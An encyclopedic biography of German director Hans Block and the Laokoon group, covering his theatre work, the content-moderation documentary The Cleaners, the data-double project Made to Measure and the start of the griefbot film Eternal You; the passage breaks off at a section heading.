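# Hans Block: German theatre director and documentary filmmaker

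## Music, theatre and the start of Laokoon, to 2017

Hans Block, born in Berlin in 1985, is a German theatre director, documentary filmmaker, author and musician. He is best known for two documentaries he directed with Moritz Riesewieck. *The Cleaners* (2018) is about content moderation, the work of deciding which posts, pictures and videos a social media platform removes. *Eternal You* (2024) is about griefbots, AI programs that imitate a dead person in conversation through text, voice or image. Block, Riesewieck and the French artist Cosima Terrasse make up Laokoon, an artists' group that turns research on digital technology into films, books, plays and radio.

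Almost everything Block has made since 2015 is joint work, and it is seldom possible to tell which partner contributed what. He is credited as sole director of much of his earlier theatre and radio work, but that work is harder to describe because most of the public information about it comes from short biographical notes from festivals, publishers and one film database. Artists often supply such notes themselves, and those about Block disagree on several points.

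### From percussion to directing

Block first trained as a musician, studying percussion as his main subject at the Universität der Künste, Berlin's university of the arts. In 2010 he began studying directing at the Hochschule für Schauspielkunst "Ernst Busch", the city's state drama academy. Filmportal's *Hans Block*, an entry in an online database of German film, places his first productions at the bat-Studiotheater, the academy's own stage, between 2011 and 2013, and at the Maxim Gorki Theater, a professional state theatre, in 2012 and 2013.

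Block gained wider notice in April 2014, when the Radikal jung festival in Munich invited *Austrian Psycho*. The festival is for young directors and has been held yearly since 2005, according to *Pressemappe zur Pressekonferenz* (2021), a press kit from its host, the Münchner Volkstheater. Block took part as a member of the collective Unkoordinierte Bewegung ("uncoordinated movement").

It is doubtful whether *Austrian Psycho* also won a prize there. Human Rights Watch's *Hans Block*, a director's biography on the website of the organisation's film festival, credits it with Radikal jung's "Best Production Prize". Filmportal and Diaphanes' *Hans Block*, a note from a publisher that has printed his texts, mention only the invitation. Both include a radio prize that Block won a year later, so it would be odd for them to leave out the top award of a well-known theatre festival. The Human Rights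 Watch biography is also imprecise about another prize in the same paragraph, describing a radio festival's drama award as an award for "best production". The Munich prize may be real, but its only source so far is one biographical note, so the invitation is safer to credit.

### Frankfurt and radio

In the same year Block moved to Schauspiel Frankfurt, the city's main theatre for spoken drama. He became one of the directors of its studio stage, the Box, and joined the small team that ran it. For a director who had begun his training only four years earlier this was a substantial post, since it gave him a say in the programme as well as productions of his own. He staged three works there:

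- *Mysterien – Unberechenbar werden* (2014), after a novel by the Norwegian writer Knut Hamsun
- *Aufzeichnungen aus dem Kellerloch* (2015), after Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*
- *Flankufuroto* (2015), by Bonn Park

Park, a contemporary of Block's, was born in Berlin in 1987 and studied playwriting and directing, according to Berliner Festspiele's *Bonn Park*. In 2011 he won an innovation award at the Heidelberger Stückemarkt, a festival of new plays, for a piece whose title translates as "The Sorrows of Young Super Mario in 2D". The title refers to both Goethe's *Werther* and a video game.

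Both novels deal with unpredictable behaviour, a theme that bears on Block's later subjects. The subtitle he used for the Hamsun production means roughly "becoming unpredictable", and the German word *unberechenbar* can also mean "impossible to calculate". Hamsun's hero is a stranger who arrives in a small coastal town and baffles everyone by acting without any motive they can see. Dostoevsky's narrator, a retired official, rages against the idea that science will one day tabulate human actions like logarithms, and insists that a person will do something harmful to himself just to prove that nobody can predict him. Years later, Block and his partners built a portrait of a stranger from her online data and asked how much of her it had captured. The productions may be connected to that project, but the only evidence is a subtitle and a choice of books, and a studio theatre's repertoire depends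 on more than one director's interests.

Block's radio play *Don Don Don Quijote – Attackéee* is his best-documented success of this period. The play, a co-production with the Ernst Busch academy, won at the 2015 Prix Marulić, a festival of radio plays and documentaries that the Croatian public broadcaster holds on the island of Hvar. According to the European Broadcasting Union's report *Stop, sit and listen* (2017), every entry must draw on unwritten cultural tradition or on a literary text from no later than 1921, the year of the first radio drama. Cervantes's *Don Quixote*, from the early seventeenth century, meets this rule.

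Block won the award in the drama category, according to the organisers' own list, Prix Marulić's *Winners by year* (2021), which names separate winners for documentary and short form. Filmportal less exactly calls it the festival's main prize. Block's entry is listed under Deutschlandfunk, Germany's national public radio station, which also won the documentary prize that year with a programme on Kafka. Götz Naleppa, a German radio artist, received a special mention for variations on Virgil for one voice and fifteen colonies of bees. The field thus had room for formal experiment, and Block's entry started from an old book, much like two of his three Frankfurt productions.

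### The partnership with Riesewieck

Moritz Riesewieck, who is the same age as Block, was born in Herdecke, in western Germany. He gained his first theatre experience as an assistant and trainee at large theatres in Berlin and Hamburg. According to filmportal's *Moritz Riesewieck*, he studied economics for a year and a half before changing to the Ernst Busch academy. In 2014 the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad, invited him to Mexico City to direct Georg Büchner's *Woyzeck*. His 2015 diploma production, *Voiceck*, went to the Heidelberger Stückemarkt, the festival where Park had won his award.

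Block and Riesewieck met at theatre school in Berlin and found that they both wanted to work on research more than to direct traditional plays, according to *Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck*, a profile that the particle physics laboratory CERN published around the time of *The Cleaners*. Filmportal, however, has them collaborating on and off since 2007, three years before Block enrolled in directing. Either they knew each other while Block was still a music student, perhaps through productions at the academy, or one of the two accounts is slightly off.

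Block and Riesewieck's taste for research is more visible in their joint work than in Block's earlier solo work. In Frankfurt he had always started from someone else's text, but with Riesewieck he started from a real situation that few people knew about, and the script came later.

### Who founded Laokoon, and when

Laokoon is named after the Trojan priest who warned his city against the wooden horse. Filmportal attributes the choice to the group's interest in "invisible" content. According to CERN, Block and Riesewieck want to expose the Trojan horses of the present, starting with the apparently safe internet and the hidden labour behind it.

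Accounts of the founding differ by as much as seven years:

| Source | Account of the founding |
|---|---|
| Filmportal | Riesewieck and Tina Ebert founded the group in 2012; Block joined in 2015 |
| POINT | Riesewieck founded it in 2014 |
| IFFR | Block and Riesewieck have worked under the name since 2007 |

The earliest date for Laokoon, 2007, comes from *Hans Block*, a short note by the International Film Festival Rotterdam, which showed *The Cleaners* in 2018. The festival probably applied the later name to the men's whole collaboration, which filmportal dates from 2007.

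The choice between 2012 and 2014 is harder. POINT's *Moritz Riesewieck*, a speaker's biography from a conference in Sarajevo, is the account closest to the events. It gives his age as 30, so it must date from 2015 or 2016. It mentions a recent Laokoon production at Ballhaus Ost, a Berlin venue for independent theatre, under the English title "The emptiness of the sky". Filmportal's account is later but more detailed, naming a co-founder and giving a separate date for Block's arrival. Its entries on the two men both give 2012, but they come from the same database and so are hardly independent. On balance, 2012 seems likelier, and 2014 may be a slip or may mark the group's first public work.

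Although the date is less clear than Block's role, Filmportal and POINT both name Riesewieck as a founder, and neither names Block as one. Block joined the existing group in the same year as his last two Frankfurt productions and the radio prize.

Filmportal describes the early Laokoon as an association of artists and natural scientists. By 2018 the group was in practice just Block and Riesewieck, and Human Rights Watch and Diaphanes both present Laokoon as the name under which the two work together.

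Cosima Terrasse joined Laokoon later. She is credited on *Made to Measure*, a data experiment for which the group began collecting anonymous donations of personal data in autumn 2020, according to the *Made to Measure* page of PACT Zollverein, a performing arts centre in Essen. PACT Zollverein's *laokoon* (2021), a page from September of that year, still introduced the group as Block and Riesewieck alone. Terrasse was therefore a member by 2021 at the latest, and quite possibly by 2020, but there is no good reason to call her a founder.

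She was born in 1990 and makes participatory art for streets, theatres and community spaces. Universität Köln's *Cosima Terrasse* (2023) lists casinos without money, feminist motorcycle jackets designed in Ho Chi Minh City, choreography for dogs and the last rites for cars. The credits for *Made to Measure* do not list her part separately. However, the project depends on strangers handing over their data, which is close to the work she was already doing, so she presumably drew on some of that experience.

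Laokoon's line-up has continued to change. Münchner Kammerspiele, another Munich theatre, has announced the group's production *Becoming Data* for summer 2027, in which an AI system is to construct portraits of five real babies live on stage from their digital traces. The theatre lists Terrasse, Riesewieck and Laura Andreß as the makers, but not Block. This does not show that he has left the group, as its members may take turns.

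### Research first

Vienna Design Week's *Gruppe Laokoon*, Silbersalz Festival's *Hans Block* and CERN's *Block, Hans (Laokoon)* describe Laokoon's way of working in nearly the same words. All three say that the group combines investigative research with artistic forms, and all give the same central question: how ideas of the human being and of society are changing in the digital age. The wording is so similar that it must come from the group itself, which makes it useful as a statement of Laokoon's aims but of little value as an independent assessment.

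Terrasse describes artistic research more specifically in her statement for Universität Köln. The group first works through the existing scholarship on a subject and notes what is still unclear, then develops a performance or another artistic form to explore that gap. On this account, a play or film is meant to continue the inquiry, not only illustrate existing findings. The method also helps to explain why the group's members move so freely between media, since they choose the form late, based on what the research left open.

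An older description by Human Rights Watch is more journalistic. It says the projects "start with investigations" and end as complex narratives. These investigations involve finding people and getting them to talk, the kind of research that led to the first film. In 2015 Riesewieck received the Elsa Neumann scholarship, a Berlin state grant. Filmportal links it to his innovative work in general, while POINT says it was for an inquiry into hidden digital labour in the Philippines. If POINT is right, the research that became *The Cleaners* began under Riesewieck's name, in the year that Block joined the group.

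## The Cleaners and the hidden work of content moderation, 2018 to 2019

*The Cleaners* is an 88-minute film about young content moderators in Manila who check posts from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. It also follows some of the people whose posts they remove. Block and Riesewieck wrote it with Georg Tschurtschenthaler, one of its producers. Neither director had made a film before.

### From a lecture to a film

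The directors date their interest to 23 March 2013, when a video of a man raping a young girl appeared in Facebook users' news feeds. Users shared it 16,000 times before Facebook took it down, Riesewieck says in *The price of a "clean" internet*, a talk he later gave with Block. The two wondered how the video had got there and why they so seldom saw anything like it, which meant somebody had to be filtering out the rest.

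Sarah T. Roberts, a media scholar who researches content moderation, pointed Block and Riesewieck to the Philippines. Riesewieck told Fortmann for *In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World* that they then needed about a year in Manila to understand the network of outsourcing firms there.

Block and Riesewieck first planned to use the research for a play. Block told No Film School in *'The Cleaners'* (2018), an interview from the Sundance festival, that they gave a lecture in Berlin after their first trip, the German media took up the subject, and film companies telephoned the next day. The lecture was probably the 2016 panel at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, where Riesewieck spoke alongside Roberts. The catalogue entry, *Commercial content Moderation*, gives the session a German subtitle that translates as "rubbish collection on the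 internet". Riesewieck had no alternative to offer at that stage. re:publica reported that he accepted that someone had to sift the material but wanted the public to look at the reasons behind it.

Riesewieck had also covered the subject in a one-man play and a radio play, which SFFILM's festival programme note *The Cleaners* (2018) calls the roots of the film. His book *Digitale Drecksarbeit* ("digital dirty work") followed in September 2017. These works are credited to him alone, although Block says they shared the research from the start.

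### Getting past the secrecy

The outsourcing firms advertised the jobs as data analysis. Recruits signed agreements not to discuss the work, even with their families, and those who handled Facebook's content had to call their client the "Honey Badger Project". Block told VICE that anyone who talked faced a €10,000 penalty, and that some moderators feared prison. One firm photographed the two directors and sent the pictures to its current and former staff with a warning. An employee angrily told them on Facebook to leave the city or something would happen to them.

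Many moderators still wanted to talk. Block told No Film School that they were proud of their work and thought the world should know about it. The directors arranged separate protection for each of them, and lawyers on the team checked what the contracts allowed the film to reveal. Rappler reported that the directors spoke to 15 to 20 moderators. Five appear in the film, according to Sundance Institute's *The Cleaners* (2018).

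The directors also had trouble filming the work, because they could not enter a working office and did not want to use hidden cameras. One moderator showed them the job at home on his laptop, dealing with each picture within two seconds. They later gained access to an office high above the city that had closed, and used it as the setting for the work, so the office scenes are best taken as a reconstruction.

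### How the work was organised

Facebook, Google and Twitter used moderators employed through outsourcing firms, which required little more than the ability to use a computer. Riesewieck told VICE that recruits were 18 or 19 and just out of school, though in the talk Block describes college graduates in their early twenties. Training lasted three to five days. In that time, Riesewieck said, recruits had to learn hundreds of examples and memorise the flags, uniforms and slogans of 37 terrorist organisations, then hand the guidelines back so that nobody could leak them.

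The directors described the route of a post as follows:

1. Software picks out a suspicious feature, such as a weapon, blood or a sexual organ, or a user reports the post.
2. A moderator in Manila looks at it and clicks "ignore" to leave it up or "delete" to remove it for everyone.
3. After a deletion, the moderator chooses a reason from about ten options, among them nudity, terrorism and self-harm.
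4. The platform uses these labels to train its software.

When an image shows child sexual abuse, the moderator sends the uploader's name, location and IP address to a private organisation in the United States, which analyses the details and forwards them to the police.

Some moderators also told the directors that the software used skin colour to look for terrorism. But Block admitted that he and Riesewieck did not know how the software worked, and the moderators saw only what it sent them.

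Most of the figures cited about the work come from the directors. Block repeated several of them in *Everything in Moderation*, an episode of the podcast *IRL*.

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| 25,000 pictures a day for each moderator | Riesewieck to VICE; Block to IRL |
| Three to five seconds for each picture | Riesewieck to VICE |
| Eight to ten hours a day | Block to No Film School and IRL |
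| About 10,000 moderators in the Philippines for Facebook, and 100,000 for all companies | Riesewieck's estimate to VICE |

The first three figures cannot all be right. At three to five seconds each, 25,000 pictures would take between 21 and 35 hours. In a shift of eight to ten hours, a moderator could view roughly 6,000 to 12,000. The larger number may describe a team's target, or screens that show many small pictures at once. Block's wording in the talk, "thousands" a shift, is safer.

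Riesewieck called the size of the workforce unknowable, and his estimate looks high. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Congress in April 2018 that the company would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year, according to BTPM NPR's *'The Cleaners' Looks At Who Cleans Up The Internet's Toxic Content* (2018). If Riesewieck was right, a large share of them worked in one country.

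### What the work did to the moderators

Moderators watched beheadings, torture, child abuse and suicide attempts. The directors told BTPM NPR that some became afraid of public places after reviewing terror attacks every day, and that others avoided intimacy with their partners after watching sexual abuse. One moderator in the film says she told her team leader on her first day that she could not review child abuse, and that the team leader replied that she had signed the contract.

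Content moderators had little psychological support. Riesewieck described quarterly sessions where a psychologist asked a whole team together whether anyone had a problem. He said nobody spoke up because they feared losing a salary that often supported eight to ten relatives.

The film includes the story of a man who reviewed self-harm content, asked several times for other work, and later took his own life. Riesewieck told VICE that the suicide rate in the industry was very high and that almost every moderator he met knew of a case. His account does not establish a rate, because several of those moderators may have heard about the same death and nobody had counted deaths across the firms.

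The moderators often felt both pride and distress. Riesewieck told the South China Morning Post that their job, in a smart building in one of the best parts of Manila, carried much more prestige than many others in the city. One woman in the film had grown up near a rubbish dump and had always feared ending up as a scavenger there. The directors emphasize this parallel, saying that Western countries once shipped their toxic waste to Manila and now send their digital waste there by cable.

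Religion helped some moderators carry on. In *What I learned about social media moderation while making The Cleaners*, Riesewieck told Buckmaster that psychologists had explained to him why people in this work need a story that gives it meaning. In the Philippines, he said, Christianity provided one, in which the moderator takes on the sins of the online world. A woman in the film calls herself a "sin preventer". Another moderator compares his work with the campaign of Rodrigo Duterte, then the country's president. According to Block, Duterte's war on crime had killed an estimated 20,000 people.

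The directors believe that the outsourcing firms used this background as a selling point. Block described a promotional video in which one firm presented the Philippines' colonial history, Spanish and then American, as proof that Filipinos share Western values. The video is good evidence of how that firm sold its services, but weaker evidence of why the platforms bought them, since low wages alone would explain the choice.

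### What disappears

The film's central argument is that moderators who apply rules in seconds, far from the events in a picture, will also remove art, journalism and evidence of crimes. The clearest example is a photograph from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, that shows a soldier terrorising a prisoner with a barking dog. A moderator whose supervisor has told him to watch for ISIS says on camera that the soldier belongs to ISIS and that the picture must be removed. Bryan Bishop recounts the scene in his review for The Verge, *The Cleaners is a riveting documentary* (2018), and calls it an "ah-ha moment" for anyone who has wondered why harmless posts vanish.

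The moderator deletes the "napalm girl" photograph, a Pulitzer Prize-winning picture of a naked child in the Vietnam War, because he correctly reads the guidelines as strictly forbidding child nudity. Better training might have kept the Abu Ghraib picture up, but keeping this one up would have required a better rule or permission to make exceptions.

The stakes are highest with footage of war, which may be the only record of civilian deaths. Airwars, an organisation in London, collects videos of air strikes that people in Syria and Iraq film on their phones, often in places journalists cannot reach. Because the videos are violent, platforms tend to remove them, sometimes as terrorist propaganda, so Airwars tries to copy them first. In their essay *What we don’t see*, Block and Riesewieck (2018) write that YouTube began testing automatic deletion in August 2017, and that within weeks hundreds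 of activists were protesting that thousands of important videos had gone. These deletions were a failure of software and did not involve the film's moderators.

These cases show that serious mistakes happen, but neither the film's examples nor the directors' figures give an error rate.

The second half of the film concerns what platforms leave up. Nay San Lwin, a Rohingya activist, accuses Facebook of inflaming the hatred behind the killing of his people in Myanmar. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, explains that platforms earn money from attention and that outrage attracts it. Roberts and David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, also appear. PARIS LA's *THE CLEANERS* lists further interviewees, including Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul, and Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager.

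Nicole Wong, who helped write content policy at Google and Twitter, comes closest to speaking for the platforms. She explains why she would allow a photograph of Saddam Hussein's hanging but not footage of the desecration of his body, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* (2018). Her example shows that somebody had weighed such cases carefully, though the moderators in Manila had only seconds to apply the resulting rules.

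The two halves together imply that platforms should delete both less and more. These demands are consistent if the fault lies in who decides what to delete and how, as Block and Riesewieck argue.

### Reception and awards

*The Cleaners* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Utah in January 2018 and opened in German cinemas that May. Block told Fortmann that some of the co-producers had wanted an American premiere. At the screening, Riesewieck noticed that the audience took for granted that a far-right street activist in the film should be allowed to speak, whereas he and Block thought Germans were more wary of hate speech.

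Most critics liked *The Cleaners*. Rotten Tomatoes counts 93% of its 29 reviews as positive, and the Los Angeles Times compared the film to the paranoid thrillers of the 1970s. Bishop also praised it but found it "rambly", and thought the moderators' stories never became the thread the directors wanted.

LePire (2018) was much harsher in his Film Threat review, *The Cleaners*, and gave the film a D+. He objected that it jumps between subjects, barely introduces its speakers and never shows how moderators learn the rules. The last objection is strong because the directors had those details and gave them to interviewers. LePire also complained that the anonymous emails shown on screen throughout are fictitious. That is a real weakness in a documentary about secret work, where viewers have to take so much on trust.

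Facebook did not take part. Riesewieck said that he and Block had contacted the company "again and again", as well as the other platforms, without reaching anyone. They had particularly hoped to hear from Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, but she never replied. Zuckerberg's promise of more staff did not impress Riesewieck, who told VICE that Facebook needed well-trained journalists because its moderators were making editorial decisions.

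The film won the Prix Europa for best European television documentary in 2018 and the audience award of the Grimme Prize, a German television prize, in 2019, according to a CERN biography of Block. The biography also lists nominations for an Emmy and the German Television Award. ITVS, an American body that supports independent documentaries, gives the Emmy category as outstanding science and technology documentary and the year as 2018 (*The Cleaners*, 2018). This is presumably the year of broadcast, since American public television first showed the film on 12 November 2018.

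### The talk and the directors' remedies

Block and Riesewieck gave their talk at TEDxCERN the same month. TED lists it as *The price of a "clean" internet* (2018), with more than two million views. A biography from ESoDoc, a training programme for documentary makers, replaces "clean" with "free", which loses the title's reference to the harm that keeping platforms clean does to moderators and the public.

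Midway through the talk, Riesewieck plays a blurred video of an air strike and asks the audience whether they would delete it. He concedes that it could badly frighten a child, then asks what if it could help investigate a war crime. The two then attack Zuckerberg's proposal that users should set their own filters. In their demonstration, Riesewieck chooses breasts and global warming but little war, while Block chooses guns and no nudity. They argue that people who never see the same things cannot discuss the same problems.

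They want such questions settled in public, by new "cosmopolitan parliaments" that reflect the diversity of users. Neither the talk nor the essay explains who would elect these bodies or how they could bind a company, and the essay calls the project utopian. The partners also differ in emphasis, though they seldom show it. Block told Fortmann that the next step should be "Dispossession. Decentralization." Riesewieck thought dispossession could be right in principle but warned that the necessary institutions did not exist. He saw state control as no solution and preferred a civic body.

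Block and Riesewieck were more confident about automation, and that part of their argument has dated. Block told VICE that a machine would never be able to read context well enough to tell a real fight from one in a play. This was a fair criticism of the image-recognition software of 2018, but AI models that interpret pictures and text together can now often make that distinction. Better software does not remove the objection they raise in the essay, where they ask who is responsible when a neural network wrongly deletes evidence of a war crime, and how anyone can correct the mistake without knowing what caused it.

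## The Digital Soul and Made to Measure, 2020 to 2022

After *The Cleaners*, Block and Riesewieck moved from content moderation to the data that platforms keep. In September 2020 the Munich publisher Goldmann released their first joint book, *Die digitale Seele* ("The Digital Soul"), about people who hope to live on after death as software. A year later Laokoon released *Made to Measure*, in which the group tried to recreate a living stranger from her Google data.

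### A book about digital immortality

Neither author is religious, and they say they never expected to write about the soul, but a 2015 news story led them to the subject. Researchers at Cambridge had announced that 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" were enough to know that person better than their partner did. The researchers had only compared guesses about answers to a personality questionnaire, but the story spread around the world.

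Riesewieck and Block (2022) describe this origin in *The End of Mortality*, the translated opening of a second Goldmann book. That book has nearly the same subtitle as the first, covers many of the same cases and is almost 200 pages shorter, so it is probably a revised edition.

They argue that the decline of religion has opened a market. Fewer and fewer western Europeans believe in God, but in most countries only a minority accept that death is the end. Users have spent fifteen years expressing their personalities in chats and posts. Developers in China, Romania and the United States hope to extract a personality from this material and imitate it after the person dies.

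The two authors travelled widely to meet the developers and their customers. New Books in German's *The Digital Soul*, a review aimed at foreign publishers, mentions James, who recorded his ailing father's life for a "Dadbot" that the family could talk to later, and Andrew, who stores all his experiences so that he never forgets them. The authors also visited the toy company Mattel, which was developing Barbie dolls that talk to children as a friend would. Eternime, a start-up that advertised immortality through a sign-up form, put them on a waiting list and ignored their questions.

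The most detailed case in the opening chapter comes from South Korean television. In a 2020 documentary, Jang Ji-sung puts on a virtual reality headset and meets a simulation of her daughter Nayeon, who had died at seven. (The review mistakenly gives the daughter's name to the mother.) Vive Studios in Seoul spent eight months on the simulation. The studio took the movements from a living child and Nayeon's voice from home videos, then mixed her voice with those of other children, who spoke the sentences.

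Riesewieck and Block call the simulation almost perfect and treat it as the first proof of what so much data makes possible. It is also good evidence of the limits, because the family's recordings preserved how Nayeon looked and sounded, but other people had to supply what she said. They notice that, as a result, the figure tells her mother that they will always be together and then that she will always remember her. Jang keeps reaching out to touch her daughter and finds nothing there.

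Riesewieck and Block use "soul" to mean whatever makes a person more than the sum of their parts, including potential the person never fulfils. A program trained on someone's messages can learn only from what that person did, so by this definition it would miss part of the soul however well it imitated the rest. Riesewieck and Block do not state this limit so firmly, and write that a copy of the way people talk, act and even think "appears to be within our grasp".

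They are more certain about the consequences. They say digital resurrection breaks a taboo and expect it to change what it means to be human. The first chapter leaves the practical questions open, including whether the family or the company holding the data may decide to bring someone back, and what happens to memory when nothing is lost.

The contents page also suggests a connection between Block's Frankfurt theatre work and his later subjects. One chapter has a section called "Man as a Barrel-Organ Stop", the narrator's image for a predictable human being in *Notes from Underground*, which Block had staged in Frankfurt. Another section takes its title from "Bobok", Dostoevsky's story about the dead talking in a cemetery. Riesewieck may have suggested both references, but they are better evidence of a link than the choice of plays alone.

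### Choosing a stranger

*Made to Measure* produced a data double, a portrait of a person built only from the data they left online. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and in 2020 Laokoon asked people across Europe to request theirs and donate it anonymously.

PACT Zollverein dates the call to autumn, but summer is more likely. The German Federal Cultural Foundation, which developed the project with Laokoon, dates it to summer. Film Platform's description gives the same date and is in the first person, so the group presumably wrote it.

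More than 100 people sent in data from Google and Facebook. The group chose one set, covering five years of a woman's life, and used only the Google data. Film Platform lists more than 100,000 data points, including searches, locations and videos watched. Studio NAND, the design studio behind the project's website, gives a figure of more than 50,000 entries but counts only searches and site visits, so both figures may be right. The studio also made a tool that helped the group look for patterns in the raw records.

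The data pointed to a woman, so Laokoon hired the actress Nathalie Köbli to play her. The group reconstructed and filmed five years of the woman's life on the main stage at PACT Zollverein, including break-ups, moves and daily routines. According to Startpage's *What does your search engine know about you?* (2026), the sets reproduced her flat and workplace exactly, with the help of Google Street View. Startpage runs a rival search engine, so it has an interest in making Google look all-knowing. Street View mostly shows buildings from outside, so the interiors must have depended on other clues or on invention.

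### From a search to a scene

In *The Google Instinct*, Terrasse explained the best-documented inference to Elena Esposito, a sociologist whose research had inspired the project. Early in the five years, the woman searched for ways to improve her body and win social approval. Google showed her advertisements for food supplements, diet programmes and fitness courses, and she clicked on them. Her interest grew and became partly obsessive. Laokoon read this sequence as a sign of an eating disorder, although Startpage reports that she had never searched for one. Terrasse confirmed that the disorder had played a role in the woman's life.

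Köbli had to turn such findings into behaviour, because she was playing emotional states as well as events. She had never even seen a photograph of the woman, but said she knew "everything about this person, their deepest secrets".

Several months later the two met. The woman's jaw often dropped as she watched Köbli act out her life, according to DataEthics.eu's *Watch This Documentary and Change Your Search Engine*. She then gave her own version of the five years. Her reaction suggests that the double got a good deal right, but it is a poor measure of how much, because one accurate secret can startle someone even when many other details are wrong.

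The mistakes Terrasse described were Google's, not Köbli's. As the woman became interested in a new career and further training, she kept receiving advertisements aimed at her older, more profitable habits. Terrasse would not simply call this an error, because she still responded to them. The advertising profile did not capture her ability to change, which came from curiosity about a different life and confidence gained in her studies.

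Terrasse concluded that the algorithm had greatly influenced the woman's life. That is harder to establish than the eating disorder, because she was already searching for ways to change her body before she clicked on the diet advertisements, and her interest might have grown without them.

Esposito was also reluctant to blame only the companies. In her conversation with Laokoon, she argued that people mostly repeat themselves, so their data biases predictions towards the past. Terrasse replied that a search engine has already narrowed the options to those that somebody can profit from. They could both be right about this case, since the habit was the woman's own and the advertising system made it profitable to keep it going.

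The experiment also had a problem with consent, which Terrasse raised herself. The woman had agreed to Google's terms and later to Laokoon's experiment, but she could not have guessed either time that strangers would find an eating disorder in her data. Afterwards she used the internet much as before, though she now wondered how Laokoon would interpret each search, including a recent one about how to become a nun.

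### The advertising auction

Laokoon wanted to expose the market that makes such data valuable. When someone opens a page with advertising space, software offers that space to advertisers with details such as the person's location, device and likely interests. The advertisers' software calculates how much this person's attention is worth and places a bid. The winning advertisement appears as the page loads. DW's *The Transparent User* (2021) describes this as selling users' data within milliseconds. The winner actually pays to show an advertisement, but the losing bidders may see the person's details too.

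Advertisements beside search results work somewhat differently, in that companies bid on search terms and Google considers an advertisement's quality as well as the price.

According to the Federal Cultural Foundation's project page, advertisers aim for "micromoments", when people are most receptive, and these are usually times when they feel vulnerable or lost. The term comes from Google's own marketing, where it covers any moment when somebody picks up a phone to find or buy something, such as a café's opening hours. Laokoon's darker reading fits the diet advertisements but few everyday searches. If people with a woman's search history click on diet programmes, the system can also exploit her eating disorder even when nobody has identified it.

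### How much one case can prove

The woman's case shows that search data can reveal an illness its owner never typed in, but not how often such an inference is correct. Many people look up diets and fitness courses, and most of them do not have an eating disorder. The group also picked her data from more than 100 sets, and anyone planning a film has good reason to pick a revealing one.

A stronger test would have used all the donors. Laokoon could have written down its conclusions about each of them in advance, asked them to mark every item right or wrong, and compared the score with that of guesses based only on age and sex.

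The artists and their data analysts pieced the woman's life together, although Terrasse often speaks of what "the algorithm" recognised. According to an entry in the Big Data Literacy database, a collection of teaching materials, the project shows what is possible even without AI. Google can process far more data than a small team, but it does not need to turn a customer's records into a coherent life story.

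Laokoon took up the question of accuracy in a lecture performance at PACT Zollverein on 30 and 31 October 2021. PACT Zollverein's *Before my very I* announces a live experiment to find out whether personal data gives insight into individual futures, though a demonstration in a theatre could not have settled this. The same text says that Google and Facebook make "precise predictions" and then asks how much truth there is in them, so the group seems to have been undecided.

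Esposito answers that accuracy alone is a misleading measure. If an algorithm predicts that a woman in Berlin will buy a red dress on 2 August, and she then sees red dresses all over the internet, her purchase makes the prediction correct without showing that anyone understood her. By this reasoning, a high success rate could be a sign of influence as much as knowledge.

### The website, the documentary and the prizes

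*Made to Measure* premiered online on 29 August 2021 as an interactive website and a television documentary. Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, showed the project that September and credits Terrasse, Riesewieck and Block as co-directors.

A visit to the website takes about an hour. Visitors watch the re-enactment and search the woman's history for answers to the narrator's questions. The site records how quickly they respond, which device they use and what they answer, and shows them their profile near the end. Studio NAND says the site collects this data without visitors' knowledge, whereas DataEthics.eu says visitors must agree to tracking when they enter. They probably agree without realising what the site will do with the data, much as the woman did with Google.

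The 52-minute documentary combines the experiment with interviews. The University of Navarra's synopsis lists the former Google engineer Guillaume Chaslot, the psychological targeting expert Sandra Matz and the privacy activist Max Schrems. It also raises the possibility of using behavioural data for the public good.

In 2021, the project won the DAME, a German media prize for work on data protection, according to klicksafe's *Data Protection Media Prize DAME 2021 awarded*. The Information is Beautiful Awards (2022) list it as the gold winner in arts, entertainment and culture, and name Studio NAND alongside Laokoon.

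A reported nomination for the Prix Europa is less certain. Vienna Design Week mentions it without a year and, in the same sentence, wrongly calls *Made to Measure* a play about digital immortality. The woman was alive and met her double, so the writer may have confused the project with the book. The nomination is plausible, since PRIX EUROPA (2021) admitted 30 digital media projects to that year's competition. The 2021 prize for online media went to a Dutch project, *The Cycle Club*.

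### Wo du mich findest

In Laokoon's next work, *Wo du mich findest* ("Where You Find Me"), the audience took the role of detective. It opened on 21 January 2022 at the Münchner Kammerspiele, though the performance took place elsewhere in Munich, in a flat whose occupant had disappeared.

Spectators gave the theatre their phone numbers and installed the messaging app Telegram. The missing person then wrote to them and sent the address of the flat. They went there alone or with one companion and had 90 minutes to work out who had lived there and what had happened, using the belongings in the flat, a laptop, voice messages and the continuing chat. Münchner Kammerspiele's *Wo du mich findest* leaves open whether a human was writing the messages, but mentions bots controlled by OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and credits a programmer for the "text AI".

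The visitors' task resembled Laokoon's in *Made to Measure*, but because a team of writers had invented the digital traces, no real person could appear at the end to correct them. The theatre quotes a Deutschlandfunk Kultur critic who felt like a kind of bot while rummaging through the occupants' private lives as Google does every second.

The theatre credits the work jointly to Terrasse, Block and Riesewieck and names no separate director. When Block and Riesewieck presented a film recording of it in October 2024, during Munich's hospice and palliative care week, the Münchner Kammerspiele said that it was about the digital traces of the dead, as was the pair's new film *Eternal You*. The original announcement had described the person only as missing.

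## Eternal You and AI copies of the dead, 2023 to 2026

Laokoon followed *Wo du mich findest* with *Keine Menschenseele* ("Not a Soul"), a play whose four main characters are digital copies of people who have died. It opened on 24 May 2022 at the Kasino, a smaller stage of Vienna's Burgtheater. Block and Riesewieck continued with the subject in *Eternal You* (2024), a documentary about the companies that sell such copies and the bereaved people who talk to them.

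### Synthetic voices at the Burgtheater

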